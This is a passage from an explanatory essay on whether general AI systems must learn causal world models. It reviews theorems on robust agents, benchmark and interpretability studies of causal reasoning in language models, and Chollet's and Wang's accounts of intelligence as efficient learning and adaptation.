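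The proof again uses the point at which the agent's choice changes. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door that opens 70% of the time. Its goal is to push the door ten times and either open it at most r times or open it more than r times, and its first action commits it to one of these. When r is 6, a good agent chooses "more than 6", which has a 65% chance of success. When r is 7, it switches to "at most 7", which has a 62% chance. Someone who sees the switch at 7 out of 10 can infer that the door opens about 70% of the time.

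If P is a true transition probability, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 24 percentage points for goals of depth 11, 7.5 for depth 101, and 2.4 for depth 1,001. Even an agent with a fairly high failure rate must therefore have an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. But an agent that aims only for the immediate result of its next action needs no such model, because it only has to pick the best action, not estimate how likely each result is. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover anything about the probabilities from such an agent.

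They tested a version of the procedure on simulated agents in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. The recovered models were still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

### Predicting what happens next is not the same as knowing the causes

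A transition model contains some causal information, because it predicts what the agent's own actions will do. But it need not show how the parts of a single state affect one another. Richens and colleagues point out that for a state made up of two variables, X and Y, almost any set of transition probabilities is compatible with either X causing Y or Y causing X.

Suppose an agent can fly to places with different weather but can't touch the barometer. Its transition model predicts that after a flight to the coast, the pressure and the needle will both probably be low. Such predictions are enough for any goal about where to go and what the weather will be on arrival, and they would be the same if the agent believed that the needle controlled the pressure. The mistake would matter only if someone glued the needle in place. An agent that knew the pressure moves the needle would then predict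 that the weather would be unaffected.

The two theorems therefore concern different kinds of new situation. An agent that faces new goals in a familiar environment must have a model of what its actions do, while one that faces changes to the environment must know more, including which correlated variables cause the others. Richens and colleagues draw the same conclusion and add that future work will have to determine exactly how much causal knowledge new goals require. So a world model that predicts well, even for many different tasks, isn't enough to show that a system has the full causal model that Pearl's supporters want.

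### How much robustness do the theorems assume?

The 2024 theorem makes the strong assumption that the agent does well after *every* local intervention on every relevant variable, and after every mixture of these interventions. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, praises the result but objects that the agent is told about each intervention directly. Real agents have to notice changes through senses that are themselves part of the world.

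Richens and Everitt partly answer this by arguing that coping with a change the agent knows about is easier than coping with one it doesn't, so the harder task requires any knowledge that the easier one does. This is correct, but it doesn't make the theorem apply to more agents. An agent that can't detect a change has to behave the same way before and after it, so it will do badly whenever the best decision has changed. Few real agents could therefore meet the regret bound unless someone told them about the changes.

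Some of the other assumptions have turned out to be unnecessary. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the causal theorem to agents whose actions affect their environment. This matters because most useful agents do. A related paper, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), gives the example of a self-driving car, which affects the flow of traffic and the behaviour of other drivers.

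*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) also extends the 2025 theorem. It requires the agent to do well only on average over a set of test goals, instead of on every one, and it allows agents that choose partly at random, as many modern systems do. If the goals are deep enough and the average regret is small, the transition probabilities that the agent's choices imply must still be close to the true ones on average, which agrees with what Richens and colleagues found in their simulations. But Nayebi proves that even an optimal agent's choices generally don't determine the answers to counterfactual questions. These theorems therefore don't show that a general system must know whether the severe patient would have recovered anyway.

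*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) also covers agents that act at random and agents that can't see the full state of their environment. The result holds even for an agent that can't tell any state from any other. Cifuentes explains that the agent only has to make the right choice at the start. There is no time limit, so after that it can wander at random until it has made the required number of attempts. In the door example, the robot would have to know how often the door opens, but it wouldn't need an efficient route to the door.

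This explanation also weakens the theorem as an account of general intelligence, because the goals in the proof test whether an agent knows the odds and hardly test whether it can plan. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. The result also depends on stating the goals in terms of the actual state of the world. If the goals are only about observations, an agent that can't observe anything useful could be optimal without knowing anything about that state.

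### Do people meet the conditions?

People almost certainly don't meet the conditions of the 2024 theorem. An experienced doctor can cope with a new drug, but wouldn't make near-optimal decisions after every possible change to the body's processes. Doctors also treated patients with bloodletting for centuries, although it usually did more harm than good. A definition of general intelligence that required this much robustness would exclude everyone, as would Majumdar's requirement of success under every distribution of tasks.

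In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection to the 2025 theorem. They argue that no realistic agent can keep its failure rate below a fixed limit for every goal, however long. An agent may know some parts of its environment well and be completely wrong about others, often without harm. For example, booking something online may depend on a few critical steps, such as logging in and submitting the form, and hardly at all on the rest of the website.

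The impossibility result that they prove is narrower than this argument. It applies only to agents that are not optimal and that choose each action from the current state and the goal, without using what happened earlier. Such an agent can't remember how many times it has already opened the door, so its failure at long goals is not surprising. Richens and colleagues allow agents to remember. Their proof also doesn't need success at every goal, since a particular set of either-or goals is enough. According to Nayebi, the size of this set grows in proportion to the depth, the number of actions and the square of the number of states. For the simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, goals of depth 50 would give a figure of roughly

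50 × 5 × 20² = 100,000.

This is far fewer than all possible goals, but it is still a lot to ask of an agent in a very small world.

Lu and colleagues propose testing one transition at a time. If an agent does well on a set of goals that depend on a single transition, the probability it implicitly assigns to that transition must be close to the truth, even if it makes mistakes elsewhere. The error also shrinks faster as the goals get longer, roughly as 1/n instead of 1/√n. This approach is more realistic, but it requires comparing the true probability with the range implied by the agent's choices. A tester could therefore use it to certify that an agent understands part of its environment only if the tester already knew how that part worked.

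People can have causal models even though they don't meet the theorems' conditions. The doctor clearly has one, although it is incomplete. The theorems show that an agent far more robust than any person must have a nearly complete causal model of whatever affects its task, but not that a human-level AI exactly as robust as a person needs such a model.

### Does the model have to be explicit?

The theorems show that someone could work out a causal model from the agent's choices, but not that the agent contains a separate model of causes that it consults before acting. The Alignment Forum post therefore calls the phrase "world model" misleading, and describes the result as a way to find an agent's "implicit behavioral causal world model". Whoever works out the model also supplies the list of variables, so an agent that thinks about the weather in quite different terms could still reveal a belief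 about pressure and rain through its decisions about umbrellas.

In an extreme case, an agent could only look up its decisions in an enormous table that lists a good one for every possible shift. This agent would satisfy the regret bound, and a questioner could recover the causal model from its decisions, but most people would hesitate to say that it understands causes. Richens and colleagues likewise say their own theorem proves that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it for planning.

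So the theorems support only a weak causal requirement, that the agent's behaviour contain the same information as a causal model. Morris and colleagues judge systems by capabilities, not processes. On that view, only this weak requirement matters, and a sufficiently thorough test of robustness would already cover it. Requiring an explicit model would need a separate argument, for example that explicit models are easier to learn or to check. Experiments are needed to find out whether today's AI systems have causal models, implicit or explicit.

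### Is it enough to be roughly right about the situations that arise?

The proofs suggest that an approximate model is often enough. An agent with a small regret can miss weak causal links, and an agent that pursues goals of limited depth can estimate the probabilities of rare events with large relative errors. If a transition has a probability of 0.1% and the agent's estimate is 1%, the absolute error is less than one percentage point, but the agent expects the event ten times too often. This hardly matters if the event is a late bus, but it matters a lot if the event is an explosion, and the agent could still do well on a test that gives explosions too little weight.

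Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to a smaller set of shifts would have a less complete causal model, though they don't prove it. Nayebi makes the related point that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent distinguishes between two situations if none of its goals depends on the difference. For example, the flying agent with the barometer could be wrong about the needle, and nobody would have a reason to call it less capable until needles began to stick.

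A reasonable causal requirement would therefore have to name the changes a system should handle. For a hospital assistant, these might include a new drug, a different mix of patients, and doctors who change their habits after reading its advice. The assistant would need to be approximately right about the causes that matter in those cases, but not about every process in the body. The requirement thus depends on which situations are chosen, just as breadth depends on which tasks are chosen.

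The requirement also depends on whether the system can learn after the change. Both of Richens's theorems are about agents that have to act without retraining. A doctor who can watch the first fifty patients on the new ward, and try different treatments on some of them, could start with a much poorer model and soon do well. Richens and colleagues expect some such learning to be necessary wherever the world is too complicated to model in advance. A fast learner could therefore cope with many new situations without already having the right causal model. But watching alone would rarely be enough, because the causal hierarchy theorem applies to the new ward too. The learner would usually have to act or make causal assumptions.

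## Do current AI systems learn causal models?

Language models often answer causal questions correctly. The causal hierarchy theorem might seem to rule out causal knowledge for them, because they learn mostly by reading, which changes nothing in the world the text describes.

A model asked whether the air gets colder higher up a mountain can arrive at the correct answer in several ways. It may just repeat a sentence from its training text. It may use a local predictive rule, such as a drop of about 6.5 degrees per kilometre, that works on data similar to its training data. Or it may use a causal model, from which it could also work out that cooling the air in a valley won't make the valley any higher. One correct answer rarely shows which of these the model did, so researchers have tried several kinds of test.

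### Causal questions in words

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argued that language models recite causal claims from their training text. A scientist could infer that altitude affects temperature from measurements in many cities and mountain ranges, but a language model can get the same fact from Wikipedia. The causal hierarchy theorem allows this, because the text supplies causal assumptions as claims that people have already worked out. A model can learn which claims usually go with which questions, and so answer causal questions correctly using correlations between words. It would pick up false claims in the same way, which would explain why it is sometimes wrong. The paper's tests suggested that the models of the time were poor even at reciting causal claims.

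People also get much of their causal knowledge by reading, and that knowledge is still causal. Zečević and colleagues accept that a model is causal with respect to a question if it has the right fact about the intervention, wherever that fact came from. Their argument is a stronger objection for new cases, because a model that only repeats what it has read can't work out the causes in a system that nobody has described.

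Early tests differed in how well they guarded against recitation. In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues studied what language models knew about real-world causes, where recitation should work best. Zhijing Jin and colleagues made recitation harder in two tests, CLadder and Corr2Cause. In CLadder, a model is given a small invented world with its probabilities and answers a question about an association, an intervention or a counterfactual. In Corr2Cause, it is given correlations between unnamed variables and has to work out what causes what. The models of the time did little better than chance on Corr2Cause.

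Recent language models do well on causal questions when the question is clear and they can collect data, although *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, February 2026) still called language models brittle on counterfactual questions. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models in invented worlds with 10 to 30 variables, where a model could request observations or set variables to chosen values. Nine of the models correctly answered at least 96% of the basic questions, such as whether one named variable affects another.

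Harder tasks included choosing a treatment that helps without harming a protected group. Claude Opus 5.5 got 94% of these harder tasks right in its best setup. Without any data, it got 49% right on a slightly larger set of similar tasks, so recitation can't explain the higher score.

### Learning to experiment by reading

Text also contains the results of interventions, not only observations. Suppose a medical journal reports that doctors gave a drug to 500 patients chosen at random, and that 70% recovered, compared with 50% of those who got a placebo. A reader learns P(recovery | do(treat)) from the doctors' intervention, without treating anyone.

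Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, argue that records of experiments can also teach a learner how to experiment. The records might show an expert setting each variable in turn, watching what happens to the others, and then using the results to achieve some goal. A learner that copies this strategy in a new system will produce the interventional data it needs. The causal hierarchy theorem is then no obstacle, as long as the learner can act after training.

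One study used systems of five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed from one episode to the next. In each episode, an agent had five steps to experiment and then had to make a particular variable as large as possible. It was trained only to imitate an expert. In the training systems, D never affected E, even indirectly, but in the test systems the strongest influence on E came from D or passed through it.

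The agent still earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the best choices more often than they matched those made by simple rules, such as repeating the action that had given the highest value, or by rules based on correlations. It can't have memorised the link from D to E, because no training example contained that link.

This is good evidence that passive training can produce a system able to discover new causes. However, planning the experiments was easy in this test because the expert always worked through the variables in order. In a second test, with ten variables, the agent learned to experiment only on the five that mattered, including in combinations it had never seen. But it was given a signal identifying those five, whereas scientists usually have to work out for themselves which variables matter.

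Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict the next word. It could apply an experimental strategy to new cases after seeing a few examples in its prompt, as long as the examples came with explanations.

### A board inside a network

Another approach is to look inside a network for a model of the process that produced its data. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million games of Othello made of random legal moves. In Othello, two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any opposing discs that they trap. The model received each game only as a list of squares, without the rules or a view of the board.

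The trained model's preferred next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. Li and colleagues then trained another copy without the games that began with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games. This copy chose illegal moves only 0.02% of the time on games it couldn't have memorised.

To test whether the model represented the board internally, the researchers trained a separate small network, called a probe, to predict what was on each square from the model's internal numbers. At the best layer, the probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for a probe trained on the internal numbers of an untrained model.

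A probe can find information that a model never uses, so the researchers also changed the model's internal numbers until the probe's output showed a change in one square. The model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Measured against that board, they averaged 0.12 errors per position, while the original predictions would have averaged 2.68. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game can produce, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59.

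Later studies strengthened the result. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the model stored each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", and that they could control its predictions by adding and subtracting internal values. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

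The impossible boards are the best evidence that the model has more than a list of familiar patterns. Predicting which moves would be legal on them is like answering "What if someone flipped this disc by hand?", though the researchers had to change the network's internal activations to pose that question.

Spiegel writes in The Gradient that other researchers found unreliable shortcuts in the same model, such as treating square B4 as empty if nobody had played there before a move to A4. Spiegel also doubts that the result extends to ordinary language, because words, unlike Othello moves, leave out much of what they describe. Both objections are reasonable, but neither accounts for the results with the altered boards. A network can have both a usable model of the board and some unreliable shortcuts.

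### What does a network do with a new task?

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used a different test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, which they call an inductive-bias probe. They gave a trained network a few examples of a new task and looked at how it filled in the rest. A network's inductive bias is its tendency to fill such gaps in one way rather than another.

For Othello it works as follows. The researchers give every board a random label, 0 or 1, and train a copy of the network on 100 labelled positions. They record the labels that the copy predicts for other positions, then start again with new random labels, 100 times in all. If the network groups positions by their boards, two sequences of moves that lead to the same board should always get the same prediction, while two that lead to different boards should agree only by chance. This gives two scores:

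- respecting the state: how reliably the predictions agree when the boards are the same
- distinguishing the state: how reliably the predictions are unrelated when the boards differ.

On both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 means that the network's predictions are uninformative.

A transformer (the type of network behind most language models) scored 0.70 and 0.62 after training on Othello, compared with 0.71 and 0.84 without that training. By this measure, learning the game didn't help and may have done harm. The trained network tended to treat different boards as the same if they allowed the same next moves. That makes sense because its training had rewarded it only for predicting moves.

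Vafa and colleagues' other results are more favourable. When they trained the networks to identify which colour had more discs on the board, the network already trained on Othello was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the one without that training. The Othello training had evidently taught it something useful about the board, even though it didn't use boards consistently when it had only 100 examples of a new task.

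### From orbits to forces

The better-known part of the study concerns planets. Johannes Kepler described their orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force,

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that predicts orbits would get from Kepler to Newton. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

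They then trained it further to predict forces. Given 1% of the correct values for planets in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas, all nonsense. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. A simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

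This comparison is a little unfair because a planet much lighter than its sun follows the same orbit whatever its mass, so positions alone aren't enough to determine the mass used in the formula. Vafa and colleagues reduced the problem by including two correct force values from each test system. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the network still didn't find Newton's law. The result shows that nearly perfect prediction doesn't guarantee a model of the mechanism, but it doesn't rule out that transformers can learn one.

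Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to the set-up. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens. Nothing in this format indicated that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places, and the network never fully learned this in training. Liu and colleagues instead supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers, added some random noise to make the network more robust, and varied how many past positions it could use.

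With only the two latest positions, the network needs to compute something like

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

The acceleration is the part that depends on gravity. In this version, Liu and colleagues could read the force from the network's internal numbers with an R² of 0.999 (R² is the share of variation explained, so 1 is perfect). With 100 past positions, R² dropped to about 0.9 for the force but was 0.998 for the measurements of the ellipse. In effect, the first network represented orbits as Newton did, through force, and the second as Kepler did, through ellipses.

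The Kepler network predicted orbits more accurately than the Newtonian one, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. So training a network to predict as well as possible can favour the less causal solution. But if a rocket pushed the planet, for example, the force law would still apply while the old ellipse would not. Liu and colleagues expect the Newtonian network to work better in such unfamiliar cases, though they didn't test this.

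Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three general-purpose language models from 2025, o3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, without saying that the values were forces. The models had to predict the values at the other positions, and mostly did so badly.

The task is easy for anyone who suspects gravity. In the published example, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) when the value is 0.000029077. The squared distance from the sun is 728.26, and

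728.26 × 0.000029077 ≈ 0.0212.

Under Newton's law, this product stays the same throughout the orbit. At (−20.28, −15.66) the squared distance is 656.51, so the missing value should be about 0.0212 / 656.51 ≈ 0.0000323. All three models were surely trained on text about Newton's law, so their difficulty was in applying it without a hint. But the test covered only five solar systems and is more than a year old, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

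Newer systems can also write down their models, which makes the models easier to check. GPT-6 Astra has done this for unfamiliar games. In *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), a language model proposes explicit mechanisms, and a statistical method picks the experiments that would best distinguish between them. Its developers caution that accurate predictions on a limited set of new tests don't prove that the system has found the right causes.

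### Agents that run their own experiments

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CausaLab*, found a gap between prediction and mechanism in a language model too. GPT-5.2, set to reason at length, solved 92% of tasks about systems with six variables when it could only observe them. But it scored only 0.471 for identifying the causal links. This score, called F1, combines how many of the true links a model finds with how many of its proposed links are true. A model that proposed nine links when there were really eight, and got four right, would score

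2 × 4 / (9 + 8) ≈ 0.47.

Observations alone often can't determine which way a causal link runs, so the low score isn't entirely due to the model's limitations. A fairer test lets the model intervene.

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Bench*, gave agents a budget for observations and experiments and asked them to find the direct causes of an outcome. The variables had meaningless names, so there was nothing to recite. The main difficulty was separating direct causes from indirect ones. Suppose that A affects B, B affects the outcome Y, and A has no other effect on Y:

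B = 2 × A

Y = 3 × B.

A has no direct effect on Y, but only a controlled experiment, which changes A while holding B fixed, shows this. When B is not held fixed, raising A by 1 raises Y by 6, so A looks like a cause of Y.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 systems when the researchers gave it the results of controlled experiments, but in only 9 when the experiments did not hold the other variables fixed. When it planned its own experiments, it rarely ran controlled ones.

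Liu, Peng and colleagues conclude that agents are much worse at designing experiments than at interpreting them, and attribute 94% of the errors in the main version of the test to poor design. That figure doesn't account for what an agent could have learned from its observations. When the researchers ran a standard statistical analysis on the observations the agents had already collected, the share of errors due to missing or inadequate evidence fell to 31%. In another 65% of the errors, the agent had enough evidence but didn't draw the right answer from it, so the agents often had trouble with analysis as well as design.

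Most of those errors came from Sonnet 4.6, and stronger models do much better. In one comparison, GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without being told to and found exactly the right causes every time. Three weaker models also began to run controlled experiments when given a written five-step procedure, but they found exactly the right causes only 87%, 73% and 40% of the time.

Astra's result is direct evidence that a current system can work out unfamiliar causes by intervening, since neither recitation nor a rule that only predicts observations can explain it. But the test systems were small and had no hidden variables, and a simple statistical program with the usual budget succeeded in 296 of 300 trials.

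Chen and colleagues set a harder problem in the other half of *ACED*. Something has reduced the output of a greenhouse, data centre or other system, and an agent has 15 experiments to find a repair by adjusting about 25 controls. The controls have realistic names, but the researchers assigned their causal roles at random, so background knowledge can mislead the agent. To pass, it has to achieve at least 90% of the improvement from the best known repair and give a mostly correct account of the causes.

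| Model | Passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 43% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | below 4% |

Gemini had been among the best at answering questions that specified which effect to measure, so doing well on those questions doesn't guarantee an ability to investigate. The two GPT-6 models usually tested a control that mattered and moved it in the right direction, but they tried a repair that worked in only about half of their investigations. In the rest, they had often changed the control by the wrong amount or missed a second one. When two independent faults each caused part of the loss, Astra found a full repair only 6% of the time.

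Some of these failures come from the harness. It gave agents only their latest result and their own notes, although they could run code on earlier data. When Chen and colleagues gave Astra its whole history, its pass rate rose from 41% in its first run to 56%. No model passed reliably even with the extra memory, so the harness doesn't explain all the failures.

Astra repaired 53% of the systems if repairs count without an explanation. A simple program that tried the controls most strongly correlated with the output repaired about 51%. Chen and colleagues don't compare either figure with human engineers' performance, so we can't tell from Astra's 43% pass rate whether it falls short of a human standard of causal reasoning. Engineers might also struggle to repair an unfamiliar system in 15 experiments when its controls have misleading names.

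## Must a general system learn quickly from what it already knows?

An engineer can repair a machine she has never seen if she can work out quickly enough how it functions. Some researchers think this ability to pick up new skills is what makes a system general, and that the skills it already has are at most evidence of that ability. The best-known version of this view is in the AI researcher François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019).

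### How to buy a skill

Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned to, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. We can't infer the same about Deep Blue, because programmers built in its ability to play chess. When a program merely records a solution its programmer found, the intelligence was in the programmer. Chollet compares such a program to the ink and paper on which someone writes a proof.

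Developers can also make a program more skilled by giving it more data. A program could store a good move for every situation it has met and, in a new situation, look up the most similar one. With enough stored examples it could master any video game, but it would be no better at anything unlike those examples. Chollet gives the real example of OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. When OpenAI let the public play against it, within days people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

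A high score therefore shows little about intelligence unless we know what knowledge and training produced it. Chollet proposes measuring a system's "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed, and how much the test differed from the training.

### The formula

Chollet's measure for a system that has to reach a fixed level of skill is

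intelligence = average over tasks T of [ω × θ × Σ Pr(C) × GD / (P + E)].

- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value that someone places on solving it.
- C is a curriculum, the sequence of situations and feedback that the system goes through in training, and Pr(C) is its probability. The sum covers only curricula after which the system reaches θ, so a system that sometimes fails to learn the task gets a lower score.
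- GD is the generalisation difficulty, from 0 to 1.
- P is the system's priors, also from 0 to 1.
- E is its experience, which has no upper limit.

The last three all depend on the length of programs. Let S be the shortest program that solves the task, and H(S) its length in bits. H(S | X) is the number of bits still needed to produce S for someone who already has X. Then

P = (H(S) − H(S | system at the start)) / H(S).

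If S is 1,000 bits long and the relevant information in the untrained system leaves 600 bits missing, P is 0.4. Knowledge unrelated to the task hardly raises P.

Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives at each step of training, added up and divided by H(S), so one unit is as much information as the whole solution contains. Information counts as new until the system absorbs it, so when a slow learner needs to see the same thing many times, each time adds to its experience. If a fast learner finishes after 10 lessons and a slow one needs 100, only the first 10 count toward the fast learner's experience, even if it receives all 100.

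Generalisation difficulty is the share of S that is still missing for someone who has both the untrained system and the simplest program that does perfectly in training:

GD = H(S | simplest training solution, system at the start) / H(S).

Chollet illustrates the idea with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 has the label "false" and 0.15 has the label "true". The simplest rule that fits both is "true if the number is above zero", but it fails if the next point, −0.1, is "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one labels −0.1 correctly, since it is 0.25 away from 0.15 and 0.65 away from −0.75. When the simplest solution to the training examples also works in the test, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the score.

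Now take two systems that always reach the same skill on a single task, and set ω and θ to 1. The task has a generalisation difficulty of 1. One system's priors and experience come to 2 units and the other's to 20:

1 / 2 = 0.5

1 / 20 = 0.05.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a difficulty of 1, one after 2 units of experience and the other after 20. A difficulty of 1 means that nothing in either system at the start helps to specify the solution, so P, the measure of prior knowledge, is zero for both. A test of skill would give them the same mark, but by Chollet's measure the first is ten times as intelligent as the second.

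The formula measures how efficiently a system learns, but not how wide a range of tasks it can learn. A program that could learn only board games, but could learn each of them from ten matches, might score very well when averaged over board games. Chollet therefore recommends comparing systems only over tasks that all of them can learn, and at a level of skill that all of them can reach. His idea of generality is efficient learning across the range of tasks that fit within human experience.

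### A head start counts against the learner

Suppose a system starts with half of the solution, so that P is 0.5. It learns the other half at the same rate as the faster system above, which needed 2 units of experience for a whole solution, so it needs only 1 unit. Its generalisation difficulty can't be more than 0.5, because at least half of the solution is no longer missing. Its score is therefore at most

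0.5 / (0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.33.

The system with prior knowledge learned just as fast and finished sooner, yet it scores lower than the one that started with nothing, because prior knowledge in effect both raises the denominator of the score and lowers the numerator. A system that began with the whole solution would score zero, as Chollet intends, because it would have learned nothing.

Whether this is fair depends on what we want to know. A Spanish speaker usually learns Portuguese faster than someone who speaks only English, but that doesn't prove a greater talent for languages. Someone looking for talent should therefore make some allowance for the Spanish, while an employer who needs a Portuguese speaker by June should hire whoever will learn it sooner.

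The formula also doesn't raise a system's score for building up useful knowledge from one task to the next. For simplicity, Chollet assumes that a system starts every task afresh, with only its built-in priors. What it learned from Spanish is either gone by the time it starts Portuguese or treated as part of the initial system, which lowers its score. Chollet says the formula could be extended to a system that learns throughout its life, but doesn't work out how.

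Chollet regards people's innate priors as the source of their fast learning, because no learner can do without assumptions. He thinks a test should discount knowledge about the world, such as what an object is, but not assumptions about *how* to learn, such as expecting events to have causes. He says the latter "are intelligence". But he admits that the boundary is fluid, and that the brain's machinery for navigation could go on either side. The formula for P can't make this distinction, because it counts anything in the initial system that helps to specify the solution.

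In practice, Chollet avoids calculating P by comparing systems that have similar prior knowledge. He suggests four kinds of knowledge that developmental psychologists think people are born with: knowledge of objects, agents that pursue goals, small numbers, and basic geometry. The original ARC puzzles, the forerunners of ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, were his attempt at a test that requires no other prior knowledge.

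### Taking away what people know

A video game experiment shows how much difference prior knowledge makes. For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, and takes a key to a door. They told players to finish as quickly as possible but didn't tell them the goal. They then changed how the game looked without changing its rules or layout, and gave each version to 120 new players.

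| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks instead of recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as enemies that look like coins | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
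| All cues about objects hidden | about 20 | about 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. With all the cues hidden, players moved almost at random and took about eleven times as long as in the original. Dubey and colleagues raised the pay, but many players still gave up, so the true slowdown was probably greater.

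To check whether the altered games were simply harder to see, the researchers tried similar changes on a smaller game with a learning program that had no knowledge of keys or ladders. Hiding what objects were, where they were, or what the player could stand on made no significant difference to the program. The program took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its network had a built-in assumption that things that look alike behave alike.

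This is good evidence for taking priors into account. The players of the hardest version were no less intelligent than the others, but they would have seemed less intelligent on a test that measured only speed. The evidence also suggests that much of what looks like quick learning in people is knowledge they already have.

But that knowledge doesn't seem to explain the whole gap between people and the program. On a simple version of the game, people needed about 3,000 key presses, which took them just under a minute, while the program needed about 4 million. At that rate, 20 minutes of play would be about 60,000 key presses, still far fewer than 4 million even though the game was larger. Other knowledge that the researchers left in place, such as that things fall and that games have goals, may explain part of the remaining gap.

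Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, 30 people saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random found hidden rewards on the way and earned almost four times as much. Chollet gives a similar example from route planning. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule. Learning familiar kinds of task quickly is therefore weak evidence that a system will learn unfamiliar ones quickly.

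### Adaptation, science and new domains

Other researchers also base generality on learning but don't divide by what the system already knew. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Pei Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". This means that the system has limited memory and speed, and that new tasks can arrive at any moment, have deadlines and be about anything. A sorting program has no intelligence on this definition, however useful it is, because it follows a fixed procedure that its designers know will work.

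Wang's definition of intelligence includes limits on time and memory, whereas Legg and Hutter called adding them "either superfluous, or wrong". Wang replies, persuasively, that people don't usually regard checking every possibility as an intelligent way to solve a problem.

Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, writes S(t) for a system's skill at time t and argues that intelligence is closer to the rate of change, S′(t). If one system scores 80 and never improves, while another starts at 20 and gains 5 points a month, the second is behind for a year, but on this view it is the intelligent one. Wang thinks this rate depends mostly on a system's design rather than on what it has learned. The video-game experiment makes that doubtful, because similar players improved at very different rates depending on how much they could use their earlier knowledge.

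Wang also judges adaptation by the attempt rather than the result, so a system that adjusts sensibly to its past experience is adaptive even if the world then changes and the adjustment makes things worse. This standard avoids blaming a system for bad luck, but on its own it could let a machine count as intelligent while failing at nearly everything. Crosby and Shevlin (2020) suggest giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, which they say would fit better with how people talk about intelligence in animals and human experts.

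Michael Timothy Bennett's *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) builds on Wang's definition. It describes an AGI as an artificial scientist, a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist does. Such a system has to set priorities, plan useful experiments, learn cause and effect, and balance gathering knowledge against using it. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, plus some more. Bennett intends this comparison to include how much data and energy each system needs. Two systems often can't be ranked this way, because each may be able to do something the other can't.

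Bennett also objects that Chollet's measure, like universal intelligence, depends on the choice of reference machine. The choice should usually matter less for Chollet's measure, because its formula uses ratios of program lengths, while universal intelligence uses program lengths as exponents. If changing the machine added 300 bits to a program, the ratios would hardly change for a solution of a million bits but could change a lot for one of 500 bits. Many puzzles may have solutions that short.

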